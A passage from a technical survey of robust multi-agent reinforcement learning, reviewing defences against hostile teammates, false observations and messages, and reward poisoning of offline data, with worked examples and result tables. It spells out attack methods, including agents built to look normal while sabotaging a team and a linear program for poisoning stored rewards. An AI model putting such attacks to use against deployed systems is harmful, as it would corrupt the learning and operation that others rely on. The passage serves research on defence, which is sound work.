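An agent that can learn from its partners' behaviour can adjust how cautious it is. Li and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a Bayesian game, in which each player has a private type and the others hold beliefs about it. At the start of an episode, each agent $i$ is randomly assigned a type $\theta_i$, which is 0 for an honest agent and 1 for a hostile one. An adversary policy $\hat\pi$, which has access to all the types, chooses the hostile agent's actions to minimise the team's reward. Each honest agent has access only to its own history. At most one agent is hostile, and it stays hostile for the whole episode.

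Agent $i$'s belief is $b_i = p(\theta \mid H_i)$, the probability of each assignment of types given its history $H_i$ of observations and actions. Li and colleagues distinguish an *ex ante* equilibrium, in which the agents choose policies using only the probabilities that hold before chance assigns the types, from an *ex interim* equilibrium, in which they use their current beliefs. Writing $V_\theta$ for the team's value under types $\theta$, the two objectives are

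$$\max_\pi\, \mathbb E_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi\, \mathbb E_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H_i)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big].$$

Suppose the agent in the two-task example faces the same partner for ten rounds, and half of all partners are hostile and always defect. An agent that must fix one action in advance chooses the joint task and earns 50 on average. An agent that updates its belief also starts with the joint task, but switches to the solo task if the partner defects. It earns 100 with an honest partner and 36 with a hostile one, for an average of 68. Knowing the partner's type from the start would raise the average only to 70. Learning also makes the joint task worth trying at much higher risk. In a single round, joining is worthwhile only if $p$ is below 60%, but with nine more rounds to come, the threshold rises to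 about 94%.

Li and colleagues prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist, possibly with randomised policies. They also prove that, as the history grows, the policy based on beliefs does at least as well against the worst-case adversary as the one fixed in advance. The formal difference is smaller than the example suggests. Their definitions allow both kinds of policy to depend on the history, and a policy with access to the whole history could in principle compute the beliefs from it.

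### Training with a belief network

Their algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, adds beliefs and an adversary to MAPPO. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The program draws the types. In half of the episodes nobody is hostile, and in the other half one randomly chosen agent is.
2. The agents play the episode. A recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one step to the next, turns each agent's history into a belief. The policy receives this belief along with the agent's observation.
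3. The belief network learns to predict the true types, which are available during training but not after deployment.
4. The adversary adjusts its policy to lower the team's reward after every batch of experience. The honest agents adjust theirs only after every fifth or tenth batch.

Because the adversary learns faster than the honest agents, they always train against an adversary that has nearly adapted to their current policies. Li and colleagues prove that such a scheme converges to an equilibrium, but they assume that a globally stable equilibrium exists, which is much of what we would want the proof to establish.

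They tested EIR-MAPPO on a repeated matrix game, a food-gathering task and a StarCraft II battle with four marines against three. As in the attacks on Go programs, they trained new adversaries against each finished team, one for every member an attacker could control.

In the matrix game, two agents score by choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. As with the two robots and two doors, the honest agent's best defence against a hostile partner is to choose its action by coin toss. This limits the score to 50 in 100 rounds, and EIR-MAPPO came close to that. In all three tasks, it performed as well under attack as a team that was told which agent was hostile, and as well without an attack as ordinary MAPPO. In the StarCraft battle, its agents learned to concentrate their fire and to pull weakened units back while a healthy one shielded them.

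Li and colleagues also tested disturbances that weren't used in training, including a teammate that acts at random, false observations, and adversaries trained against other methods. Averaged over all the disturbances, EIR-MAPPO's reward was 6% above the baselines in both the matrix game and food gathering, and 25% above them in StarCraft. The StarCraft battle is a lenient test because the hostile marine can't shoot its teammates, so the three honest marines still face an equal number of enemies.

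Some or all of the gain may come from memory rather than from the beliefs themselves. The baseline without beliefs appears to have had no memory, since the listed settings give the policies feed-forward networks and only the belief network is recurrent. Giving the baseline a recurrent policy would show how much of the gain comes from memory alone.

### How quickly should trust run out?

The share of hostile episodes in training acts as the team's prior, its initial belief that a partner is hostile. This prior matters when honest agents sometimes fail too. Suppose an honest partner helps in 90% of rounds and a hostile one helps in only 30%, to avoid suspicion. Each failure is seven times as likely from a hostile partner, so it multiplies the odds of hostility by seven. An agent with a prior of 50% becomes 87.5% sure that its partner is hostile after one failure. The joint task is now worth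 less than 4, so the agent gives up on its partner, even though honest partners also fail in one round out of ten. With a prior of 1%, an agent that looks only at the next round keeps cooperating through three failures in a row and stops after the fourth.

The suspicious agent loses good partners, but it loses fewer rounds to bad ones than the trusting agent does. A training prior of 50% therefore suits a team that expects frequent attacks, though Li and colleagues did not test other values.

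Beliefs also offer little protection from an adversary that waits. Suppose again that half of all partners are hostile and honest partners never fail, but in the last of the ten rounds the joint task is worth 200 and the solo task 80. If a hostile partner defects at once, the honest agent works alone from then on and earns 112. If the partner helps for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, the agent earns only 90. Yet the agent is right to trust its partner in the last round, because its belief is still 50% and the joint task is worth 100 on average, against 80 for the solo task. Li and colleagues' long-run result assumes that beliefs converge to the truth, but against such a partner they don't converge before the damage is done.

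### When the attacker's aim is unknown

The adversary in EIR-MAPPO always tries to minimise the team's reward. Real hostile or faulty agents may behave differently. A broken robot has no aim, and an attacker who wants to divert one delivery may prefer the rest of the system to run normally. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) extends the Bayesian game to a continuous range of types, each with its own objective.

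No team can train against every possible objective, so they sort attacks by the damage they do. They first train an ordinary team without attackers and call its policy the reference policy $\pi_0$. Let $V(\pi_0,\hat\pi)$ be this team's value when one given member follows the attack policy $\hat\pi$ instead. The severity of the attack is

$$\eta(\hat\pi) = \frac{V_{\max} - V(\pi_0,\hat\pi)}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}},$$

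where $V_{\max}$ is the value without an attack and $V_{\min}$ the value under the worst attack on that member. Severity therefore runs from 0 to 1, and they divide this range into $K$ equal bands. In one StarCraft battle, $V_{\max}$ is 15.3 and $V_{\min}$ is 4. With four bands, the second contains the attacks that reduce the reference team's value to between about 9.7 and 12.5.

The team then trains against the most damaging attack in each band. "Most damaging" refers to the current team $\pi$, whereas the band depends on the reference team $\pi_0$. An attacker therefore has to play with both teams, lowering the value of one while keeping the value of the other between the band's limits $l$ and $h$. Kazari and Dán turn this into the problem

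$$\min_{\hat\pi}\; V(\pi,\hat\pi) - \lambda \log\big(V(\pi_0,\hat\pi) - l\big) - \lambda \log\big(h - V(\pi_0,\hat\pi)\big).$$

The logarithmic terms push the attacker away from the limits of its band, and the push grows as the reference value nears a limit. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the term for $l$ pushes with a force of 0.1 when the reference value is 1 above that limit, and with a force of 10 when it is 0.01 above. Noisy estimates near a limit can still move the attacker out of its band, so the practical version of the algorithm limits the size of each update, as proximal policy optimisation does. If the attacker leaves the band anyway, the next update steers it back.

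The complete method, called BATPAL, works like this:

1. Each iteration draws either no attack or a victim and a severity band.
2. The current team and the reference team each play a batch of episodes with the chosen attacker.
3. A recurrent belief network learns to predict the victim and the band, and the team's policy takes its output as an input.
4. The team updates its policy to raise its reward, and the chosen attacker updates its own within its band.

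EIR-MAPPO is the special case with a single band. BATPAL draws all types with equal probability, so with four bands at most a fifth of its training episodes are free of attacks.

Kazari and Dán justify the bands by proving that, for an attack in band $k$, a policy trained for that band falls short of the best possible response by at most $k/K$ of the range from $V_{\min}$ to $V_{\max}$. But their proof shows that the reference policy, which has no defense against attacks, already satisfies this bound. The bound also doesn't cover the single policy that BATPAL trains for all bands at once. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

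### What BATPAL achieved

The table gives win rates in a StarCraft battle with five agents, one of them hostile. Gen-Maxmin trains against an adversary that attacks at random in half of the steps, and RAP trains against a population of worst-case adversaries. The last column shows a team trained specifically against the attack being tested.

| Attack | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO | Attack known |
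|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| BATPAL's most severe band | 70% | 7% | 5% | 8% | 0% | 73% |
| Trained against EIR-MAPPO | 38% | 20% | 4% | 17% | 0% | 65% |
| ACT | 72% | 35% | 22% | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| DYN-1 | 52% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 10% | 83% |
| DYN-2 | 71% | 56% | 57% | 74% | 38% | 90% |

No method was trained against the last three attacks, ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2. All three are designed to minimise the team's reward. DYN-1 and DYN-2 are also designed to make the hostile agent look normal to its teammates, with DYN-2 placing more emphasis on this.

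BATPAL had the best result against most attacks and lost no performance when there was no attack. In Kazari and Dán's figures for the four main environments, it beat the other robust methods in seven of twelve comparisons on the attacks those methods trained against, which is weaker than their claim that it almost always does so. In the food-gathering task, for example, BATPAL scored 0.38 against Gen-Maxmin's attacker, while Gen-Maxmin scored 0.68, on a scale where 1 is the best result.

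They also say BATPAL has almost no regret against various unseen attacks. This is true of ACT in the table, where knowing the attack in advance would add only 3 points, but for DYN-1 the gap is 31 points. DYN-1 also produces the widest gap of the three unseen attacks in the other three main environments. A team loses most when it fails to recognise an attack that does serious damage while looking normal. DYN-2 looks even more normal than DYN-1 but does less harm.

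EIR-MAPPO did much worse here than in Li and colleagues' tests. In food gathering, it reached 0.59 without an attack, compared with 0.97 for ordinary MAPPO. The tasks here are different and probably harder, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that EIR-MAPPO does not balance trust and caution well on every task.

BATPAL's win rate against ACT in the five-agent battle fell from 72% to 33% without the belief network, and to 42% when the team trained against four fixed attackers instead of the bands. Surprisingly, replacing the estimated belief with the true type also cut the win rate, to 34%. Kazari and Dán attribute this to the type recording only how severe an attack is, not what the attacker does. The drop could also come from a loss of memory, because the belief network is again the only recurrent network in the listed settings. With three bands instead of four, the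 win rate was 16%.

Training BATPAL took 10% to 19% longer than training EIR-MAPPO. Extending BATPAL to several victims is harder because the team would need a type for every possible group of victims, and ten agents can form 120 groups of three. Kazari and Dán trained a ten-agent team this way, and it won 32% of battles when ACT controlled two members and none when ACT controlled three.

These tests seem to have used the same attackers for every method instead of training new ones against each finished team. In Go, several defences withstood fixed attacks but failed once an adversary trained against them. BATPAL may therefore be weaker than the table suggests against an attacker that can train against it.

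### Attackers with a limited budget

Other methods vary the number or timing of the attacks and don't require the agents to identify the attacker. Phan and colleagues (2021) proposed adversarial value decomposition (RADAR), which allows for several attackers at once by splitting the agents into honest and hostile teams of varying size. As in QMIX, each team learns a joint value made up of its members' individual values, so every hostile agent learns how its own actions contribute to the damage. Kazari and Dán's tests and the later StarCraft comparison described below don't include RADAR, so they don't show how it performs against newer attacks.

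Yuan and colleagues (2023) instead limit the number of attacks. In their method, ROMANCE, the attacker can alter actions in at most $K$ steps of an episode. It picks an agent and replaces its action with the one with the lowest estimated value for that agent. A team trained against a single attacker would learn to resist only one pattern of attack, so ROMANCE evolves a population of attackers, keeping those that do serious damage and differ from one another. Any agent can be attacked, but each attack affects its action for only one step.

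This preparation did not protect the team against a permanent takeover. In the five-agent battle, Kazari and Dán found that ROMANCE won 97% of the time without an attack, 23% against BATPAL's mildest attacker and 5% against ACT. They point out that the comparison is unfair, because ROMANCE assumes a limited number of attacks and these attackers had no limit. The results still show how far a team's win rate can fall when it relies on that limit and attackers exceed it.

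*Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) introduces MARTA, a method in which an adversary proposes a faulty action for every agent at each step and a separate switching policy decides which agent, if any, will malfunction. At most one agent malfunctions at a time, but it can be a different one at the next step. The switching policy receives the negative of the team's reward, minus a penalty $c$ for every fault. In the version with a budget, it also takes into account how much of the budget is left.

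The penalty $c$ makes the adversary selective. If $c$ is 1, a fault that would lower the team's reward by 0.2 isn't worth causing, but one that would lose a battle is. The designer can adjust $c$ to make the team more or less cautious, much like the share of hostile episodes in EIR-MAPPO. If $c$ is zero, the adversary can cause a fault at every step without penalty. If $c$ is high enough, the adversary causes no faults and training is the same as for an ordinary team.

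### Attacking the helpers

A team can learn to survive isolated attacks by having other agents help the victim. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack on these helpers in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The attack first alters the action of one randomly chosen agent. Over the next few steps, it alters the actions of the $m$ teammates most likely to respond, such as a medic about to heal the victim.

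To identify these teammates, the attacker estimates how much team value the first attack destroyed, then calculates how a learning update that compensates for the loss would change each agent's action values. It next targets the agents whose preferences would change most. A transformer predicts future states so that the attacker can estimate the damage an attack would do at each of the next 20 steps and favour the moments when the team is most vulnerable. This method requires access to the team's value functions, which an outsider would rarely have.

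The budget is measured in steps, not altered actions. Four attacks, each with one initial step and three follow-up steps, use 16 steps. If each follow-up step hits three agents, the attacker alters 40 actions, compared with 16 for an attacker that targets one agent per step. Some of the extra damage may come from the larger number of altered actions rather than from the choice of victims.

The corresponding defence, WALL, trains the team against this attack, and Lee and colleagues report that it was more robust than earlier methods under a wide range of attacks. A year later, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, described an attack that WALL handles badly. The attacker splits the team into two random groups and tries to cut the connection between them. It blanks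 out the parts of each group's observations that reveal most about the other group, and replaces some of the smaller group's actions with ones that have as little connection as possible with what the other group does. In StarCraft battles, WALL often did well against the Wolfpack attack, but its win rate dropped sharply under the new one.

A method called IBAL trains the team against the new attack. It did better than ROMANCE, WALL and several other methods under random disturbances, gradient-based false observations, and the attacks that ROMANCE and WALL had trained against. It also coped better with missing teammates, although its training hadn't included any absences. With one randomly chosen unit disabled, it won 88% of battles with eight marines and 89% in a ten-unit battle. But a missing agent is a milder problem than a hostile one, because it can't mislead the others.

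Lee and colleagues also varied how many agents could be in the smaller group. A team of eight marines learned well with groups of up to four. In the five-unit battle, groups of one worked best, and larger ones made the attack too severe for the team to learn a robust policy.

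## What protects agents from false observations and messages?

An attacker can make a team fail without controlling any of its members, by altering the observations or messages they receive. If a warehouse robot sees a wall that isn't there, it stops in the aisle, and the robots behind it stop too. Most defences either make each agent's policy less sensitive to small changes in its input or limit the influence of any one message.

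### A true state behind false observations

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, model the problem as a state-adversarial Markov game. Each agent $i$ has its own attacker, who knows the true state $s$ and shows the agent a state $\rho^i$ from a permitted set, such as all states within a sensor's margin of error. At each step,

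$$\rho^i_t \sim \chi^i(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad a^i_t \sim \pi^i(\cdot \mid \rho^i_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, \mathbf a_t),$$

where $\chi^i$ is the attacker's policy. The agents act on the false states, but the true state determines the reward and what happens next. All agents share one reward, which the attackers try to minimise.

If the attackers' policies were fixed, this would be an ordinary cooperative problem with partial observation, and the agents could learn to correct for the distortion. But a worst-case attacker adapts to the agents. Let $\bar V_\pi(s)$ be the value of the joint policy $\pi$ from true state $s$ under the most damaging attack.

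In a robust Markov game, an agent knows its state and can prepare for the worst case in each state separately. When observations can be false, several states can produce the same observation, and the agent has to respond the same way in all of them. Han and colleagues prove that there may therefore be no policy that maximises $\bar V_\pi(s)$ in every state, and no robust Nash equilibrium.

Suppose one of two doors is open, and a team earns 1 for each of its two robots that goes to the open door. The attackers can make either door look open. If both robots always go left, whatever they see, the team earns 2 when the left door is open and nothing when the right one is, and the payoffs are swapped if they always go right. No policy guarantees 2 in both states, so no policy is best in both.

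This game has no robust Nash equilibrium either, because each robot's policy would have to be a best response in each true state. The robot would have to go left after every reading the attacker uses when the left door is open, and right after every reading the attacker uses when the right door is open. This is possible only if the attacker uses different readings in the two states, but then the attacker could fool the robot by swapping them.

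Han and colleagues instead weight each state by the probability that the game starts there. A robust agent policy solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{s_0}\left[\bar V_\pi(s_0)\right],$$

and they prove that one exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. If the left door is open 70% of the time, the solution is always to go left, which earns 1.4 on average. The robots then earn nothing whenever the right door is open, so a designer who worries about rare starting states would have to give them extra weight.

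The RMA3C algorithm trains each agent's policy alongside a network that generates false states. In a simulated task where three agents must cover three landmarks, RMA3C teams averaged a score of −401 against trained attackers, compared with −516 for M3DDPG, −538 for MADDPG and −572 for MAPPO. RMA3C's score under attack was close to the −389 that MADDPG scored without any disturbance. However, the attackers came from RMA3C's own training rather than from new training against the finished team.

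### Penalising abrupt changes

The attackers in the door example can make one state look exactly like another. Many sensor errors are smaller, and a policy that doesn't react sharply to small changes can withstand them. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, call a policy $L$-smooth if

$$\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s')\right| \le L\,\|s - s'\| \quad \text{for all states } s \text{ and } s'.$$

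If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and every observation is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, they prove that false observations change the policy's value by at most

$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a changed action can affect all later rewards, and the other because the attacker can attack at every step. With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 2, while values range from −10 to 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is uninformative because it is 200, the full width of the range from −100 to 100.

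Bukharin and colleagues point out that the theorem also covers a team if we treat the joint action as a single action. But small changes add up across agents. If ten agents each have a policy with $L = 1$ and each receives an observation off by 0.01, the joint action probabilities can change by up to ten times as much as one agent's, and the bound is ten times larger.

Smoothness can also reduce performance. If rewards and transitions vary gradually with the state, a smooth policy can be nearly optimal, though the theorem allows the policy to change more sharply as it gets closer to the optimum. At the edge of a cliff, for example, the best action changes abruptly, so a smooth policy responds too slowly. Bukharin and colleagues argue, however, that a policy that depends on such a fine distinction is usually not robust.

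Their method, ERNIE, adds a penalty to each agent's training objective. For agent $k$ with observation $o_k$, Lee and colleagues write it as

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(\pi_k(\cdot \mid o_k + \delta),\ \pi_k(\cdot \mid o_k)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. The program searches for the small change $\delta$ that alters the action probabilities most, then adjusts the policy to reduce the effect. This can make training unstable, because a small change in $\delta$ can cause a large change in the policy. ERNIE therefore lets each policy update anticipate how the search would respond.

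Lee and colleagues tested ERNIE on six StarCraft maps with an attack that alters one random agent's observation at each step, moving every entry by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the estimated value of the agent's action. On average, ERNIE teams won 85% of battles under attack, while ordinary QMIX teams won 74%. Both won 97% without an attack, so smoothness did not lower the average win rate in these tests. QMIX teams that had trained on this attack won 97% of battles under it.

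### Certifying an action

A penalty makes abrupt changes in the trained network less likely but does not rule them out. Randomised smoothing, a method from image classification that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, gives a guarantee. The agent makes many copies of its observation, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry, runs its policy on each copy and takes the most frequent action.

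Suppose one action wins with probability $p$, which is more than one half. If an attacker shifts the observation by $\delta$, the noise has a new centre and $p$ may fall. The noisy observations that lead to this action form some region, and the region that loses the most probability is the one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, on the side towards which the attacker pushes. That boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original observation, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The shift brings the centre closer to it by $\|\delta\|$, so the action's new probability is at least

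$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half, and the action keeps winning, as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.1 and a robot moves up in 90% of the noisy copies, the radius is $0.1 \cdot 1.28 = 0.128$. The agent has to estimate $p$ by sampling. If the robot moves up in 900 of 1,000 sampled copies, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least about 0.87, which gives a radius of 0.11. The radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the more entries the attacker alters, the less each can change. If all 75 entries of an observation change equally, a radius of 0.128 allows each to change by only about 0.015. More noise widens the radius only if the robot still chooses the same action about as often.

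The certificate also doesn't show whether the action is good. A policy that always drives a robot into the nearest wall could still have a large certified radius. Each certificate covers only one agent at one step, so four robots that act for 64 steps need 256 certificates. If even one of these has a small radius, an attacker can use that step to send one robot into a doorway and block the other three. The team is then in states that the original certificates don't cover. Certificates based on sampling can also be wrong. If each has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the 256 is wrong could be as high as 25.6%.

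A certificate for the team's return would limit the total loss even if some actions changed. In *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) credit Mu and colleagues (2023) with the first such method for cooperative teams. The method certifies the agents' actions by smoothing, corrects for the number of certificates, and derives a lower bound on the team's reward.

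### Robots on a shared grid

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Four robots must reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid within 64 steps. They share one policy, and each sees a 5-by-5 window with separate layers for obstacles, other robots and a hint about the direction of its goal. The attacker can alter every entry by up to $\epsilon$.

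The first method, Adv-PPO, adds attacked observations and a penalty much like ERNIE's to proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Ahmed computes the attacked observations from a frozen copy of an ordinary policy. The learner soon stopped exploring when the attacker instead adapted to it. The program also keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack rather than the one with the highest ordinary reward. The second method fine-tunes this policy with MACER, a training term that rewards a larger smoothing radius.

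The table gives the share of robots that reached their goals, over 21 settings that range from gradient-based attacks to random sensor noise.

| Training | No attack | Average under attack | Worst setting | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO, fine-tuned with MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
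| Copy of Adv-PPO, trained separately with MACER | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The last policy has the largest radius and the worst results. It learned only from situations that the original Adv-PPO policy had visited, and it reached others once deployed. The certificates can't explain the fine-tuned policy's success either, because at $\epsilon = 0.2$ a change to all 75 entries can have a length of 1.73, about twelve times that policy's mean radius. The certificates also apply only to a smoothed policy, while the robots use the unsmoothed one because smoothing lowered success without an attack to about 65%.

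The 2.5% figure for ordinary PPO is hard to reconcile with another result. Ahmed attributes it to an attack that takes a single gradient step with $\epsilon = 0.2$. A ten-step attack with the same limit should usually be at least as strong, but PPO still reached 72.5% under it in the worst of five attempts. Either another of the 21 settings produced the 2.5%, or the ten-step attack is far from the worst case. The second explanation is possible because the attack is designed to change each robot's next action rather than to make the team fail. Under the ten-step attack, the fine-tuned policy reached 82.5% at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and 75.8% at $\epsilon = 0.3$, where PPO reached 42.5%. All these results come from small grids with four robots.

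### Choosing which message to attack

Messages give an attacker another way in, and some matter much more than others. The attacker in *Finding the Weakest Link* knows the agents' networks and can alter some of the messages that reach one agent. It works as follows:

1. For each incoming message, the attacker computes how strongly small changes would push the receiver towards a bad action, and uses the total as the message's score.
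2. It selects the highest-scoring messages, and as its victim the agent whose selected messages have the highest total.
3. If that total exceeds a threshold, it alters the messages by a distance of at most 1 each. Otherwise it waits.

Earlier attacks of this type were designed only to change the victim's action. The new ones steer the victim towards the action with the lowest estimated value, or favour each action according to how much worse it is than the best.

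The experiments covered five tasks and two ways of communicating. Agents either shared their full observations or learned to send one of four short signals, a method called RIAL. The table shows the average result without an attack and the worst result under any tested attack, including older ones.

| Task and measure | Shared observations: no attack | Worst attack | RIAL: no attack | Worst attack |
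|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, agents at the goal (of 3) | 2.70 | 2.27 | 1.85 | 1.47 |
| Predator-prey on a grid, prey caught (of 6) | 4.68 | 4.02 | 4.33 | 4.24 |
| Predator-prey with diagonal moves, prey caught (of 6) | 3.96 | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.98 |
| Small traffic junction, collisions | 0.01 | 1.64 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Large traffic junction, collisions | 0.14 | 22.0 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

In the large junction, with up to twenty vehicles, the new attack caused 18 collisions per episode when used in half of the steps, compared with 15 for the best older method. Ranking the messages contributed little to this, as random messages did slightly more damage, reducing the team's reward to −228 compared with −218 for ranked ones. But when the attacker merely tried to change the vehicle's action, the reward was −31, close to the −28 without an attack. Vehicles can only stop or go, so both versions push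 them towards the same alternative. The difference probably comes from which vehicles and moments the attacker picks.

Each RIAL signal is a pair of numbers such as (1, 1) or (1, −1). Neighbouring signals are 2 apart, so an attacker who can move a message by only 1 can't turn one signal into another, and a receiver could undo most such changes by rounding to the nearest valid signal. A stronger attacker could replace the signal, so RIAL's signals may look safer than they are.

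In navigation with shared observations, attacks that altered messages in a quarter of the steps raised the average reward from 1.56 to about 2 in several cases. The agents had evidently not learned the best policy, and the altered messages led them to better actions.

### Filtering messages and letting them vote

A receiver can try to judge which messages to believe. In ADMAC, a method that Liu and colleagues describe, agent $i$ scores its possible actions with

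$$v_i = f(h_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\, g(o_i, m_j),$$

where $h_i$ summarises its own history, $m_j$ is the message from agent $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is a learned estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the message is reliable. Suppose two honest messages each add 1 to the score for stopping, and a false one adds 5 to the score for going. With equal weights, the agent goes. With weights of 0.9 for the honest messages and 0.1 for the false one, stopping leads by 1.8 to 0.5.

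The attacker in this model may replace a message with anything. If the false message could add 50 instead of 5, a weight of 0.1 would no longer be enough. An attacker who knows how the receiver estimates reliability could also design a message that looks reliable.

Voting avoids the need to identify the liar. The receiver draws many random subsets of $k$ messages, works out which action it would take on the basis of each subset, and chooses the action with the most votes. If $c$ of the $n$ messages are false, more than half of the possible subsets are free of false messages when

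$$\binom{n-c}{k} > \frac12\binom{n}{k}.$$

With nine messages, two of them false, 21 of the 36 possible pairs contain no false message. That is more than half, so the condition holds for pairs. It fails for triples, because only 35 of the 84 possible triples contain no false message. Even if each message votes alone, the condition holds only if fewer than half of the senders are corrupt.

When the condition holds and the receiver counts all subsets, an action that wins more than half of the votes has the support of at least one clean subset. Lying senders therefore can't force an action that no honest messages support, but they can still decide which of two actions wins when both have some honest support. Using small subsets also discards information. If only one of nine senders can see an approaching truck, its warning appears in 8 of the 36 pairs, and the other 28 pairs may outvote them.

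### Losing sight of teammates

Agents also learn about each other by observation, and an attacker can block that too. In the interaction-breaking attack of Lee and colleagues, described earlier, the attacker cuts the connection between two groups of agents. It estimates how much one group's actions reveal about each entry of the other group's next observations, then sets the highest-scoring entries to zero. In a battle with eight marines, cutting one off from the other seven means setting 35 of its 80 observation entries to zero, which turned out to be the entries that show its teammates.

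Teams trained with IBAL, the corresponding defence, won 78% to 92% of battles under this attack on six maps. ERNIE teams won at most 18%, and the best result for any other defence was 39%. The comparison favours IBAL because no other team had trained against blanked observations. On three maps with random units and starting positions, IBAL won only 33% to 50% of battles under attack, although it beat the other methods tested there.

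Lee and colleagues also tried filling the selected entries with false values instead of zeros during training. With one of eight marines disabled, the win rate fell from 88% with IBAL's zeros to 78% with random noise and 38.5% with gradient-based false values. But a disabled teammate probably looks much like zeroed entries, so this test provides little evidence about how well training with zeros prepares a team for plausible false values.

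## Can agents learn while others corrupt the learning?

The defences described so far prepare a team for attacks that come after training. An attacker can also interfere with the learning itself, by altering stored data, by sending false reports to a server that pools the experience of many learners, or by adapting its play to what a learner does. The learner has different information in each case. Any stored record may be false, but reports to a server can be grouped by sender. An opponent who adapts sends no false data, so filtering the data does not help.

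### Poisoning stored rewards

*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who changes only the rewards in a record of past play. The attacker chooses a target joint policy $\pi^\dagger$, which need not be an equilibrium of the real game. It then makes each agent's target action a dominant strategy, better than the agent's other actions by at least $\iota$ whatever the other agents do.

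In a game with one state and one step, the cheapest attack solves

$$\min_{r^\dagger} \sum_{k}\sum_i \left|r_i^{\dagger,(k)} - r_i^{(k)}\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_i^\dagger(\pi_i^\dagger, a_{-i}) \ge R_i^\dagger(a_i, a_{-i}) + \iota$$

for every agent $i$, every other action $a_i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. Here $r_i^{(k)}$ is agent $i$'s reward in record $k$, and $R_i^\dagger$ is its average reward after the changes. This is a linear program, and Wu and colleagues show that the attack remains one in games with many states and steps.

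Suppose the data contain 400 rounds of chicken, 100 with each outcome, and the attacker wants both drivers to go straight. Each driver already prefers that when the other swerves, since it earns 7 instead of 6. When the other goes straight, a driver earns 2 by swerving and 0 by crashing. Raising both rewards to 2.1 in the crash records removes this reason to swerve:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
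|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row goes straight | 7, 2 | 2.1, 2.1 |

Going straight is now dominant for both drivers. If they trust the data, they crash every time and earn 0. The attack changes each driver's reward by 2.1 in each of the 100 crash records, a total change of 420. With only ten crashes on record, the total would be 42, so rare outcomes take less change to falsify.

Learners that allow for sampling error are harder to fool with so few records. The attacker must make the lowest plausible value of the target action exceed the highest plausible value of every alternative. If an outcome has no records, the attack can be impossible against some learners. Wu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the attack to work. With two agents, five actions each, 100 states, ten steps and 95% confidence, it requires about 1,600 records of every joint action in every state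 at every step, or 40 million transitions in total. Thorough data make this attack more certain to work, though they also help a learner when the data are not corrupted.

An attacker can waste effort by attacking each agent separately. Suppose an agent's first action earns 3 if its partner chooses the first action and 1 if its partner chooses the second, while its second action earns 2 or 0 in the same cases. The first action is always better by 1, so an attacker who wants the agent to choose it doesn't need to change anything. But if the data mostly pair the first action with the reward of 1 and the second with the reward of 2, the second action has the higher average reward. An attacker who ignores the partner's action would then change the data unnecessarily to make the first action look better.

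The curse of multiagency makes it harder for an attacker to make a target action dominant in large teams, because the action must be best against every combination of the other agents' actions. With ten agents and five actions each, there are almost two million such combinations for each agent, and for some datasets the attacker has to change rewards for all of them.

In two-player zero-sum games, the attacker can settle for less. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, make the target the only Nash equilibrium of every game that the victims might infer from the data. For a target without randomisation in a one-step game, this requires only

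$$R(a_1, \pi_2^\dagger) < R(\pi^\dagger) < R(\pi_1^\dagger, a_2) \quad \text{for all } a_1 \ne \pi_1^\dagger,\ a_2 \ne \pi_2^\dagger,$$

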